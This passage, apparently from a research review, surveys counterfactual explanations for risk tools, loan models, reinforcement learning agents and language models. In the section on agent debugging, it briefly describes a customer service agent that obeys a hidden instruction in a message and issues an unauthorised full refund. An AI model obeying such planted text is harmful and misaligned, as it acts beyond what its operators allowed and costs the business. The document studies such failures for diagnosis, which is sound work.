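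Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is the reason. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently. The tool's counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's past record, which no defendant could have altered by the time of the arrest. Judges used to asking about the defendant's actions would look for a real change in the case and, on hearing there was none, would think there was nothing left to consider.

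This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without legal training. Lawyers also know a counterfactual much closer to the tool's. As Yacoby and colleagues mention, employment discrimination cases often depend on whether a manager would have made the same decision if the worker's race or gender had been different. Lawyers in these cases imagine a change to the worker to learn something about the manager. Judges might therefore have understood the explanations better if the researchers had presented the tool as the decision-maker under examination. Another possible reason is that several judges already gave the tool little weight, and one said of its recommendations, "I never look at these", so they had little use for knowing how easily a score would change.

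The study can't show how common the mistake is, because it covered eight judges from two states, each working through four or five invented cases with one screen design. What they said aloud may also differ from how they would decide in court. But they averaged 16 years on the bench and already knew the tool, so inexperience doesn't explain the confusion.

One judge did see a use for the counterfactuals in evaluating the tool instead of the defendant. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive, and might trust it less. An overseer should react the same way.

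### How far the statement reaches

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a bank customer who understands that a counterfactual explanation is about the model but could still be refused a loan after following it. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank rejects her application and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would be enough. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But the counterfactual holds only for her present age and income, and both will have changed by then.

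Her plan relies on the counterfactual being stable, meaning it still works if other facts change somewhat. If she saves more than she needs to, she also relies on monotonicity, which means a larger change in the same direction works too. If she advises a friend in similar circumstances to save another $10,000, she assumes what the paper calls stability around the input.

These assumptions have exact definitions. Write f for the model's score, t for the cut-off, x₀ for the applicant and x′ for the counterfactual.

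- The counterfactual is monotone in a feature if the score stays at or above t however far that feature rises beyond its value in x′.
- It is stable if there is a box around x′ in which every input scores at least t.
- It is stable around the input if there is a box around x₀ in which the model refuses everyone as they are, but approves them all after the same change, x′ − x₀.

In one of the paper's examples, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts people's incomes, and the counterfactual fails if the person works more hours than it suggests. The paper also proves that if a counterfactual has neither kind of stability, and the model could be any continuous function, the counterfactual provides no information about how the model treats other inputs. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so a model that approves one altered applicant might approve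 or reject the next. Monotonicity alone doesn't help, because it covers only a single line of inputs, and almost no real applicant is exactly on that line.

Minimal counterfactuals do badly by this standard because they lie on the decision boundary, so no box fits around them. A reader who knows that a counterfactual is minimal also learns that the model refuses everyone closer to the original applicant. But the lender can't promise anything about approvals near the counterfactual unless it moves the counterfactual slightly past the boundary.

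The paper's remedy is an explanation card, on which the provider states the limits within which the counterfactual holds. One sample card uses a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's savings exceed a certain sum. All inputs that follow the same path through the tests get the same answer, so the provider can find the limits in the tree. The card advises a refused applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger sum would also work, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. But a new job or another dependant might change the decision. The card also states that the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

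The model determines these limits, whereas the designer chooses the width of the boxes in Maragno and colleagues' method. But a card can still suggest something false. Another sample card is for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week and has a predicted low income. It suggests a master's degree and 32 hours a week, but guarantees a favourable prediction only if the person's education "does not exceed a master's degree". Many readers will conclude that a doctorate would bring the prediction back down. It might, but the guarantee covers only one path through the tree, and a neighbouring path could lead to the same favourable prediction. An auditor needs to know whether the model's prediction changes at the limit or only the provider's guarantee ends there.

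### What else would change

A guarantee about the model's inputs doesn't tell an applicant which inputs will change together in her life. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance comes to at least $225,000. One applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. The usual search would tell her that she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people who want to buy a home save part of what they earn, so that

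balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount

Her personal amount is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If her salary rose to $85,000, her balance would be 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her total would be 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. A $10,000 raise would be enough, although the search returned a raise of $25,000.

This calculation uses an intervention, the standard way to treat a counterfactual in causal modelling. It has three steps. The first is to work out the background conditions from what actually happened, here the personal amount of 2,500. The second is to set one fact to a new value, regardless of what would normally cause it. The third is to recalculate everything that depends on that fact, leaving its causes as they were.

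The alternative is backtracking, which keeps every causal rule in place and infers what must have been different earlier to produce the new fact. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) gave what they believe is the first general formal account of it in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. Suppose the same applicant's balance had been $28,000. Under an intervention, the extra $3,000 appears in her account and her salary stays the same, whereas under backtracking, she might have had $28,000 because she earned $85,000. The two readings lead to different decisions, and both decisions can differ from the result of a calculation that keeps all other inputs fixed.

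| Supposition | All else fixed | Intervention | Backtracking to a higher salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of $85,000 | $210,000, refused | $225,000, approved | $225,000, approved |
| Balance of $28,000 | $215,000, refused | $215,000, refused | $225,000, approved |

Backtracking often has more than one answer. The applicant might also have had $28,000 because she was thriftier on her old salary, and then the bank would still refuse her. In a three-variable example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, an intervention gives a final value of 3, while backtracking gives 3, 3.5 or 4, depending on which background conditions change. They prefer the smallest change to those conditions, so someone again has to choose a measure of distance.

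Most philosophers have favoured something like interventions, but von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people switch between the two readings depending on the context. In the experiment with the simple device, people who thought that component A must have been off if C was off were backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also quote the philosopher James Woodward, who considers backtracking important for diagnosis. A loan officer who wonders how an applicant came to have $28,000 in the bank is reasoning backwards, while an applicant deciding whether to ask for a raise has to reason forwards.

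Most explanation methods do neither. A program can change the salary, leave the balance alone and run the model without any information about how people save. Of the 29 methods that Verma and colleagues tabulated in 2020, only three took causal relations between features into account. Most methods that do so need a complete diagram of which features affect which, something Verma and colleagues call "rarely available in the real world". More recent methods, including those in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) and *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), generate backtracking counterfactuals by keeping the causal rules and adjusting the background conditions, but they also need a causal model.

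Karimi and colleagues propose a causal form of recourse, which looks for the easiest set of interventions that would lead the model to approve the person once all the consequences have followed. They prove that, in general, an applicant who changes only the facts listed in an ordinary counterfactual is guaranteed to reach the situation it describes only if those facts affect no others. At the imaginary bank, ignoring the consequences only means asking the applicant to change more than necessary. In another of their examples, it could make the advice useless. A model might recommend a higher site for a rice paddy, but if every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not improve.

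Causal recourse requires much more knowledge than an ordinary counterfactual. The provider must know how strongly each feature affects the others and must assume that no hidden factor influences several of them. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true causal model. It offers probabilistic methods for providers who know only which features affect which and have data to estimate the rest. One method estimates the effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that learning the causal model from data also relies on the assumption that there are no such hidden factors, which is sometimes unrealistic.

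Mistakes in the causal model can harm the applicant. If she saves only a tenth of her raise, her balance will be $26,000, her total will be $215,000 and the bank will refuse her again. The ordinary counterfactual, a balance of $30,000 on her present salary, doesn't require any assumption about how she saves.

Causal recourse can also mislead an overseer. Suppose an auditor reads that "a salary of $85,000 would have been enough" and assumes the balance stayed at $25,000. The $10,000 raise then seems to have closed a $25,000 gap by itself, so the auditor will overestimate the weight the model gives to salary by a factor of two and a half. Learning the model's rule requires the version that keeps everything else fixed, while predicting how many people the bank will approve after a general rise in wages requires the version in which savings follow salaries.

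### Wording that states the claim

A provider can rule out most of these mistakes by stating exactly what it did. For the invented lender's applicant, the explanation could read:

> When we reran the model with three years at the address instead of two and every other entry unchanged, it approved the application. This was a test, and the applicant's record has not changed. If the other entries stay the same, any longer time would also lead to approval. At exactly three years, any fall in income would lead to a refusal. Other applicants may need a different change. The test shows how the model works, so it is not evidence that people who stay longer at an address become more likely to repay.

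Only the warning in the last two sentences resembles something that researchers tested in these studies and found to work. Tešić and Hahn tested their note under favourable conditions, since people saw a reminder of it before answering the questions and finished the task in about nine minutes. Someone who reads a notice once and acts on the explanation months later may not remember it. The sentence on the applicant's record may not prevent misreading, because the judges still misread counterfactuals after coaching had taught them what a counterfactual was. Xuan and colleagues suggest that explanations should state their limits, but they didn't test such statements, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* leaves user studies of its cards to future work.

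The full wording is also eight sentences long, and much of the argument for counterfactuals was that they are short. Tešić and Hahn point out that more complex explanations can take longer to process and leave people less satisfied. A lender could shorten the text for each reader, since the applicant most needs the sentences about time and income, and the auditor most needs the first sentence and the last two.

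Another approach, suggested by Yacoby and colleagues, is to let judges ask the tool about specific changes instead of giving them a list. A judge who removes an old missed court date from the form and runs the tool again can hardly mistake the result for the defendant's real record. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, controlling the search settings did not improve beginners' understanding of the model, but those beginners had no particular question in mind. A judge has one after hearing that the defendant missed court two years ago and has since completed treatment.

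## Explaining the actions of an agent over time

The invented lender's model judges each application separately. By contrast, an agent, such as the software that drives a car, makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state (situation) the agent may be in.

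A counterfactual about an agent can change the state, an earlier action or the goal. Suppose an automated car is stuck behind a lorry and picks whichever option has the lower cost, where

cost = seconds of delay + 2 × collision risk in per cent

Waiting takes ten seconds and carries no risk, so its penalty is 10. Overtaking causes no delay but carries a 4 per cent risk, so its penalty is 8. The car overtakes, meets an oncoming van, accelerates instead of braking, and crashes.

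| What changes | Counterfactual | What it suggests fixing |
|---|---|---|
| The state | If the van had been closer, raising the risk to 6 per cent, the car would have waited | How the car estimates risk |
| An action | If the car had braked when it met the van, it would not have crashed | How the car reacts in an emergency |
| The goal | If the formula had multiplied the risk by 3 instead of 2, the car would have waited | How its makers trade time against safety |

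All three are true. Most people would probably mention the braking, since they tend to imagine changing recent events and controllable actions. But a developer who fixes only the braking will still have a car that will run a one-in-25 risk of a collision to save ten seconds.

The goal is easy to change here because it is a number in a formula. A policy stored in a neural network has no such number, so to find out what the agent would have done with another goal, a developer has to change the reward and train a new agent. The new agent may also differ from the old one in other ways.

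### Changing what the agent sees

Most early counterfactual explanations changed the state. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) built a network that redraws a frame of an Atari game, changing as little as possible, so that the agent should choose a different action. To test it, they asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to work out which of two agents playing Space Invaders was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship, which shoots at approaching aliens from the bottom of the screen, but it scored about as well as the normal agent.

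Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which was faulty. They then studied ten counterfactuals per agent and guessed again. Half of them saw redrawn frames, with the changes highlighted. In that group, 17 of 30 were right at first and 27 afterwards. Nobody had identified the fault from the videos, but 60 per cent did after seeing the counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million as the most similar ones in which the agent had acted differently. Their correct guesses fell from 19 to 14, though the drop could be due to chance. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the clue.

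The redrawn frames for the faulty agent never moved the ship, which was the clue to its fault. People could notice this only by comparing several frames, and any single frame may have been wrong. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reran the method on the same two agents and found that the redrawn frames produced the intended action only 17 or 18 per cent of the time. This check may have been too strict, because the agents normally see four successive frames and the check showed them one redrawn frame four times, which removes all movement. Even so, an overseer could have found the fault from the whole set of frames while believing several false statements about individual decisions.

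Huber and colleagues based their own method on programs that turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. The method sorts frames by the action the agent chooses, then learns to turn frames from one group into frames from another. The new frames produced the intended action between 46 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the agent.

They tested whether this method helped people recognise an agent's goal. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards. One earned most for eating blue ghosts, another only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five frames for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to it. The average score out of 3 was 0.8 for people without counterfactuals, 1.18 for people with Olson and colleagues' frames, and 1.65 for people with the new frames.

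This is good evidence that changing the state can reveal a goal, although the selection of participants may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals. Nobody in the group without counterfactuals could be excluded for this reason, and that group kept all 30 of its members, while the group with the new frames lost seven.

Knowing the agents' goals did not help people choose between them. The three groups did about equally well when asked which agent should play for them if they wanted to score the most points or survive the longest. Huber and colleagues think choosing well also takes knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but in Pacman an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. The counterfactuals did not make people more satisfied either. The group without counterfactuals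 rated its explanations 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the group shown Olson and colleagues' frames. The group shown the new frames was no more satisfied than the group without counterfactuals.

### States the agent could reach

A redrawn frame may show a state the agent could not have reached. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a car that would have avoided a crash in either neighbouring lane. Another vehicle was already in the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. Telling the agent to use the left lane would therefore be useless, although an unreachable state can still show an overseer what a policy responds to.

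The earlier *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for counterfactual states by trying out sequences of actions from the real one. It measures reachability as the number of actions needed. Two positions in a game can look almost identical and still be many moves apart if a wall separates them. The search also favours states that the agent would probably reach by following its own policy, and in which it would still choose the new action if chance events changed the situation along the way.

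They compared these counterfactuals with Huber and colleagues' in a simple game about shooting a dragon. After studying ten explained decisions by an agent, people predicted what it would do in ten new states. The 63 people shown reachable counterfactuals were right 76 per cent of the time, and the 58 shown the others were right 71 per cent of the time. The difference is significant, but reachability may not explain it. In the researchers' tests on this game, RACCER's counterfactuals always changed the agent's action as intended, while the other method's did so 58 per cent of the time. When people had to choose between a thrifty agent and a fast one, the groups were right 53 and 59 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

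Preferring likely paths helps people predict ordinary behaviour. If an agent nearly always picks up a blue key, an explanation of what it would do with a red one may mislead. But an overseer also needs to know how the agent behaves in unusual situations. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, used a second program to steer an agent into unfamiliar but reachable places, then returned control to the agent and filmed what it did. They asked people to recognise how the agent would continue from a new starting place and to predict whether it would succeed. People who saw these films did better on one of the two tasks than people who saw films of the agent's ordinary behaviour.

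### Changing an earlier action

ACTER searches for a slightly different sequence of past actions that would have prevented a failure. It generates many sequences, combines and alters the best ones, and keeps those that no other sequence beats on every criterion. One criterion, recency, favours changes to later actions, an idea Gajcin and Dusparic took from psychology.

In a highway driving game, the agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. ACTER searched for changes to the agent's last five actions and found a way to avoid 89 per cent of the crashes. The reported averages fit a penalty that rises from 1/15 for changing the last action to 5/15 for changing the earliest. The printed formula gives every step the same weight, which could not produce those averages.

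Results from simpler methods, which changed only one action, show how hard it is to know in advance which step to blame. In the highway game, the best of these methods changed an action the agent had been unsure about and avoided 53 per cent of the crashes. In a game about growing a tomato plant, the plant often died because the agent did not harvest it in time. There, changing an action the agent had been unsure about never worked, but changing one it had been confident about worked in 90 per cent of cases.

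Gajcin and Dusparic argue that "drive a little slower" is more useful advice than "never enter that street". That is true for someone who wants to avoid the next crash. But if the car has learned to prefer dangerous streets and turned into one six actions before the crash, a search limited to the last five actions cannot find the mistake.

They also tested whether the explanations helped people diagnose crashes. In ten examples, all 60 participants saw which actions to change, but only half also saw what the car should have done instead. Everyone then judged nine new crashes without explanations.

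| | Full counterfactual | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

People who saw full counterfactuals, which added a recommended action, did no better, but they rated the explanations as more useful and were more confident that they understood the car. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind taught people anything. Developers who know how such agents work might have learned more.

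*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) notes that researchers had used counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games. The paper applies several methods to a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. One of these, a version of RACCER that changes the agent's past, took about 71 seconds to explain a decision, which would be too slow for someone supervising the system live.

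### Explaining a driving decision

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that explains the decisions of an automated car. CEMA uses Quillien and Lucas's account of how people select causes, rather than just a single preference from psychology, and Lucas is one of its designers. In one example, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. CEMA explains the lane change in three steps.

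1. It rewinds a simulation of the traffic to a point before the lane change.
2. It runs the simulation forward 100 times. The other vehicles head for different destinations, with probabilities that come from the car's own predictions.
3. It checks which actions by other vehicles tend to go with the lane change across the 100 runs, and reports the strongest, such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down".

To explain what the lane change was for, CEMA compares the runs with and without it. The main difference was that changing lanes shortened the journey.

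CEMA therefore borrows both parts of that account, closeness to the facts and correlation with the outcome. It uses the car's traffic predictions in place of the listener's sense of what is normal, and unlike people, it gives no extra weight to a driver who broke a rule. To stay close to the facts, CEMA keeps everything before the rewind point and simulates everything after it, whereas the original account keeps each fact with a certain probability.

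To find causes in the traffic, CEMA rewinds only to the start of the car's previous manoeuvre. Anything earlier is the same in all 100 runs, so it can't correlate with the decision. CEMA therefore favours recent causes, even though it has no rule about recency. The car's goals are also the same in every run, so for the invented car, CEMA could report that overtaking saved ten seconds and that the lorry was slow, but not that the formula gave too little weight to risk.

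Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people write explanations of the car's behaviour in four situations. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of these and CEMA's explanations, and rated CEMA's at least as highly as the human ones. People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations trusted automated vehicles slightly more than people who answered beforehand. This difference is hard to attribute to CEMA, because the mixture contained five human explanations for every one of CEMA's. The study also did not test whether people could predict what the car would do or notice when it made a bad decision.

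### When the fault lies further back

Many newer agents are built on language models, which carry out tasks by reasoning in text, calling software tools and reading the results. In 2025 and 2026, research on counterfactuals for these agents has mostly been about helping developers find the step that went wrong. Studies of whether such explanations help people oversee the agents are hard to find.

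In some cases from the debugging research, the last step is clearly the wrong one to change. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings incorrectly at step 16, and the team gives a wrong count at step 19. Changing step 19 would correct the answer but leave the faulty comparison in place. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but the agent had decided to do so one step earlier.

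Researchers disagree about which step to blame when a different action at any one of several steps would have changed the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) blames the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Shah blames the last step where letting the agent decide again could still have prevented the failure.

Shah's rule solves a problem with rerunning agents that behave partly at random. Suppose the customer service agent would grant the refund in 40 per cent of attempts. If a developer reruns it from the order lookup, refunds fall from 100 to 40 per cent, because the agent also makes the later decision again. Refunds also fall to 40 per cent if the rerun starts at the decision, but stay at 100 per cent if it starts at the next step. The rule correctly identifies the decision rather than the harmless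 lookup.

But Shah's rule can also select a safeguard instead of the original error. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy at step 2, and a check at step 6 would catch the mistake in half of all attempts. Shah's rule selects the check, while the rule from Zhang and colleagues selects the misreading. A developer may want to improve both, but a developer told only about the check might never learn that the agent misreads the policy.

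Finding the earliest mistake takes a lot of work. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automatic method, which used a language model to read the logs, found the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. The study used models available in early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

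Even a better reader of an agent's log would only be guessing what would have happened if the history had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should restore a saved state, change the history the agent sees, and run it again. They cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that changed something few people reading a log would think to change, which is who appeared to have made a claim. Models pointed out a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory instead of the model's own reasoning.

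Rerunning an agent can also give a false answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from copies of each. The copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 when it was 20 per cent. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. This test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final result was the same every time, so it doesn't show how often such errors would mislead a developer.

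Counterfactuals are also difficult to construct for conversations, because a user might have responded differently if the assistant had given another reply. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) presents a method that changes one of an assistant's earlier replies and then replays the user's original messages, so the altered conversation may be one that would never have taken place.

A badly learned goal may not show up as a mistake at any particular step. Suppose training has taught the customer service agent to please whoever writes to it. Any method that changes one step at a time will still identify one step as the cause, because correcting the decision there would have prevented that refund. Shah's software allows a more useful comparison because it can also replace the model from a chosen step onwards. If a different model receives the same history and always refuses the refund, the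 developer has good reason to suspect the original model's policy. The developer can then give the original model many other improper requests, without hidden instructions, and see whether it grants those too.

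## Letting a language model write its own counterfactuals

Searching for an altered input, or replaying an agent from a saved state, takes a separate program and many runs. An overseer can just ask a language model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have had to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at 110.

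The reply looks like the result of a search, but the model may have written it without testing anything. An overseer can check the reply in three steps.

1. The model receives a case and makes a decision.
2. The overseer asks it to revise the case so that its decision would have been different.
3. The overseer submits the revised case in a fresh context, as if it were a new one, and sees whether the decision changes.

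A model's context is all the text it has to work from when it answers. By the end of step 2, the context contains the first decision and a request for a case that would reverse it. If the overseer asked about the revised case in the same conversation, the model could give the answer it had just been told to aim for, or stick to its first one. The overseer would learn how the model continues that conversation, but the doctor needs to know how it will assess the next patient's record, which will arrive with no earlier conversation.

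### Too large or too small

To judge whether a counterfactual is minimal, a researcher has to know the nearest valid one. That is rarely possible with ordinary text, because there are too many ways to edit it. Mayne and colleagues therefore built three small datasets that contained every possible case. In one, models decided from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 (1,920 cases). In another, they decided from a house's area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether its price was above $1.5 million (1,600 cases). The third was about heart disease (1,936 cases). Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, decided every case, so the researchers knew each model's whole decision boundary and could look up what it would decide about any revised case.

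They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range, then averaging over all the features. The excess distance is a counterfactual's distance minus that of the nearest valid one. For example, suppose a model predicts a price below $1.5 million for a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor. The nearest house it puts above that price is the same except that it has 4,000 square feet. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is (2,000 / 9,500) / 4 = 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is (0.84 + 0.50 + 0.67 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, and the excess distance is 0.75 - 0.05 = 0.70.

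Each model revised every case twice, in separate conversations. One request set no limit on the size of the change. The other asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision and explained how to calculate distance. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Dataset | Valid, no limit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
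| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always reversed their decisions but found the exact minimal counterfactual only 2.89 per cent of the time. When they had to make the smallest change, they found it 14.9 per cent of the time, and most of their changes were too small to reverse the decision. The low excess distances in the last column include only valid counterfactuals. A tiny change is valid if the case was already close to the boundary, so a model can get a low figure without knowing where the boundary is.

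The oversized changes were often extreme. When o3 had to revise a house's features so that it would price the house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. That answer is valid, but it would be the same for a cottage and for a house just below the threshold, so it doesn't show which feature mattered or how much. People also make larger edits than necessary, but they usually aim for a clear example of the new class, and a house with every feature at its maximum is not typical of expensive houses.

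Suppose the invented lender replaced its formula with a language model. If the applicant asked what would have got her the loan, she might hear that she needed an income of 90,000, no missed payments and 15 years at her address. If she asked for the smallest change, she might hear an income of 41,000, which could still be too low. An auditor would learn little from the first answer and would get a false idea of where the boundary lies from the second.

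### Ruling out simpler reasons

An unstable decision boundary is an unlikely explanation for most of the models' failures, although the evidence comes from only one model and the simplest dataset. Mayne and colleagues wrote the income question in 50 different ways and put each version to Llama 3.3 70B, with its answers set to vary more than usual. The model's decisions were consistent except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4 per cent failed under all 50 wordings.

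Difficulty calculating distance may have held back the weaker models, but it doesn't seem to explain o3's failures. When the models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three trained to reason at length before answering were right at least 98 per cent of the time, and the others between 58 and 72 per cent. Only 40 per cent of o3's minimal counterfactuals for houses were valid, even though it made no mistakes in 1,000 trials of the distance test. In further tests, Llama showed the same trade-off between valid and minimal counterfactuals under three other measures of distance and 20 rewordings of each request.

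The remaining explanation is that the models did not predict their own decisions well. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while revising houses. The model interpreted "smallest" well, but it never explicitly tried to predict its own decision. It relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often wrote as if another model were making the decision. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that told it to imagine being shown each revised house in a new conversation. It followed the plan, but the share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

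A person would also use general knowledge about houses to explain a price. An explanation based on that knowledge can be sensible but have little to do with how the model decided.

### Edits that match human evidence

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measured separately whether models' edits worked and whether they looked sensible to people. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks, deciding whether a film review was positive or negative and deciding whether one statement followed from another. In both datasets, people had already marked the words they thought justified the correct answer.

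The researchers reran the model on each edited text to see whether its decision changed, measured how much of the original text was left, and calculated what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked. This last measure, which can be called the human match, shows whether the model changed the evidence a human reader would point to.

They also varied the request. In the plain version, they asked the model for a minimal edit that would reverse the decision. In an evidence-first version, they asked it to list the words that had caused its decision, then change only those words. In the sample prompt, a review calls a film dull and predictable and complains that it failed to engage the audience. The model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage", then rewrites the review to call the film engaging and enjoyable.

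Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the evidence-first request made explanations look more human while making them less faithful. Their detailed results support a narrower version of that claim. With ten models and two tasks, there are 20 comparisons between the two requests. The evidence-first request raised the human match in 18 of them, but it lowered the share of edits that changed the decision in only nine. Six of those nine came from the three largest Qwen models, which have 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The averages for those models and for the other seven are:

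| | Plain request | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| **Three largest Qwen models** | | |
| Decision changed | 90% | 84% |
| Human match | 46% | 53% |
| Closeness to the original text | 76% | 82% |
| **Other seven models** | | |
| Decision changed | 50% | 54% |
| Human match | 37% | 44% |
| Closeness to the original text | 74% | 79% |

The clearest case is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews. Its human match rose from 42.5 to 60.2 per cent, while the share of edits that changed its decision fell from 92.0 to 82.4 per cent.

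An overseer who judged that model's explanations by how sensible the edited words looked would have preferred the request that produced more false explanations. For the other seven models, the same overseer would have chosen the better request, but only by luck, because the human match rose by about as much in both groups.

It is unclear why the larger Qwen models did worse. Kalyvas and colleagues think the edits reflected the structure of the prompt instead of what drove the decision. But the evidence-first request also made the edits smaller, and Mayne and colleagues found that smaller changes fail more often, so some edits may have failed because they changed the right words too little. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the request also shrank the largest Llama model's edits without making them fail more often.

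Human match and faithfulness did, however, both rise with model size. On film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's decision rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest, and the human match rose from 33 to 50 per cent. A high human match may therefore indicate a capable model, but it does not show that a particular explanation is true. Even an edit that looks human and changes the decision can, like any single counterfactual, leave out something else that mattered, such as the name of the film's director.

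### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how well it wrote counterfactuals. Kalyvas and colleagues found that model size mattered more than anything else they varied. Size had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of edits that changed the model's decision, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in that share.

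| | Mayne and colleagues | Kalyvas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 27 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| What the model revises | Numbers and categories | Words in a text |
| Standard for a small change | Distance beyond the nearest valid case | Similarity to the original text |
| Valid when asked for a minimal change | 20 to 36%, average by dataset | 82 to 94%, largest model in each family |

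The disagreement is partly due to the range of model sizes. Averaged over all tasks and requests, the Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters changed their decisions with 32, 45 and 79 per cent of their edits. The models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters reached 83, 92 and 90 per cent. Most of the gain came at sizes below the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues are known to have tested, and there was no gain from 32 to 72 billion. The average gain of 12 points per doubling covers the whole range, so it is a poor guide to how a larger model would perform.

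The tasks also differ. A model can reverse a verdict on a film review by replacing "dull" with "brilliant", which only requires matching a word to its opposite. To find the smallest change to a house that reverses the verdict, the model has to predict whether its own verdict changes at 3,500 or 4,000 square feet.

The measures make this difference larger. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" goes much further past the boundary than replacing it with "watchable", but both edits change one word and leave most of a long review unchanged. Kalyvas and colleagues' measure of closeness therefore hardly penalises overshooting, whereas excess distance does penalise it. Kalyvas and colleagues say that their edits are small changes to the text, not proven minimal counterfactuals. Their high success rates are best compared with Mayne and colleagues' results with no limit set, where nearly every model succeeded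 nearly every time.

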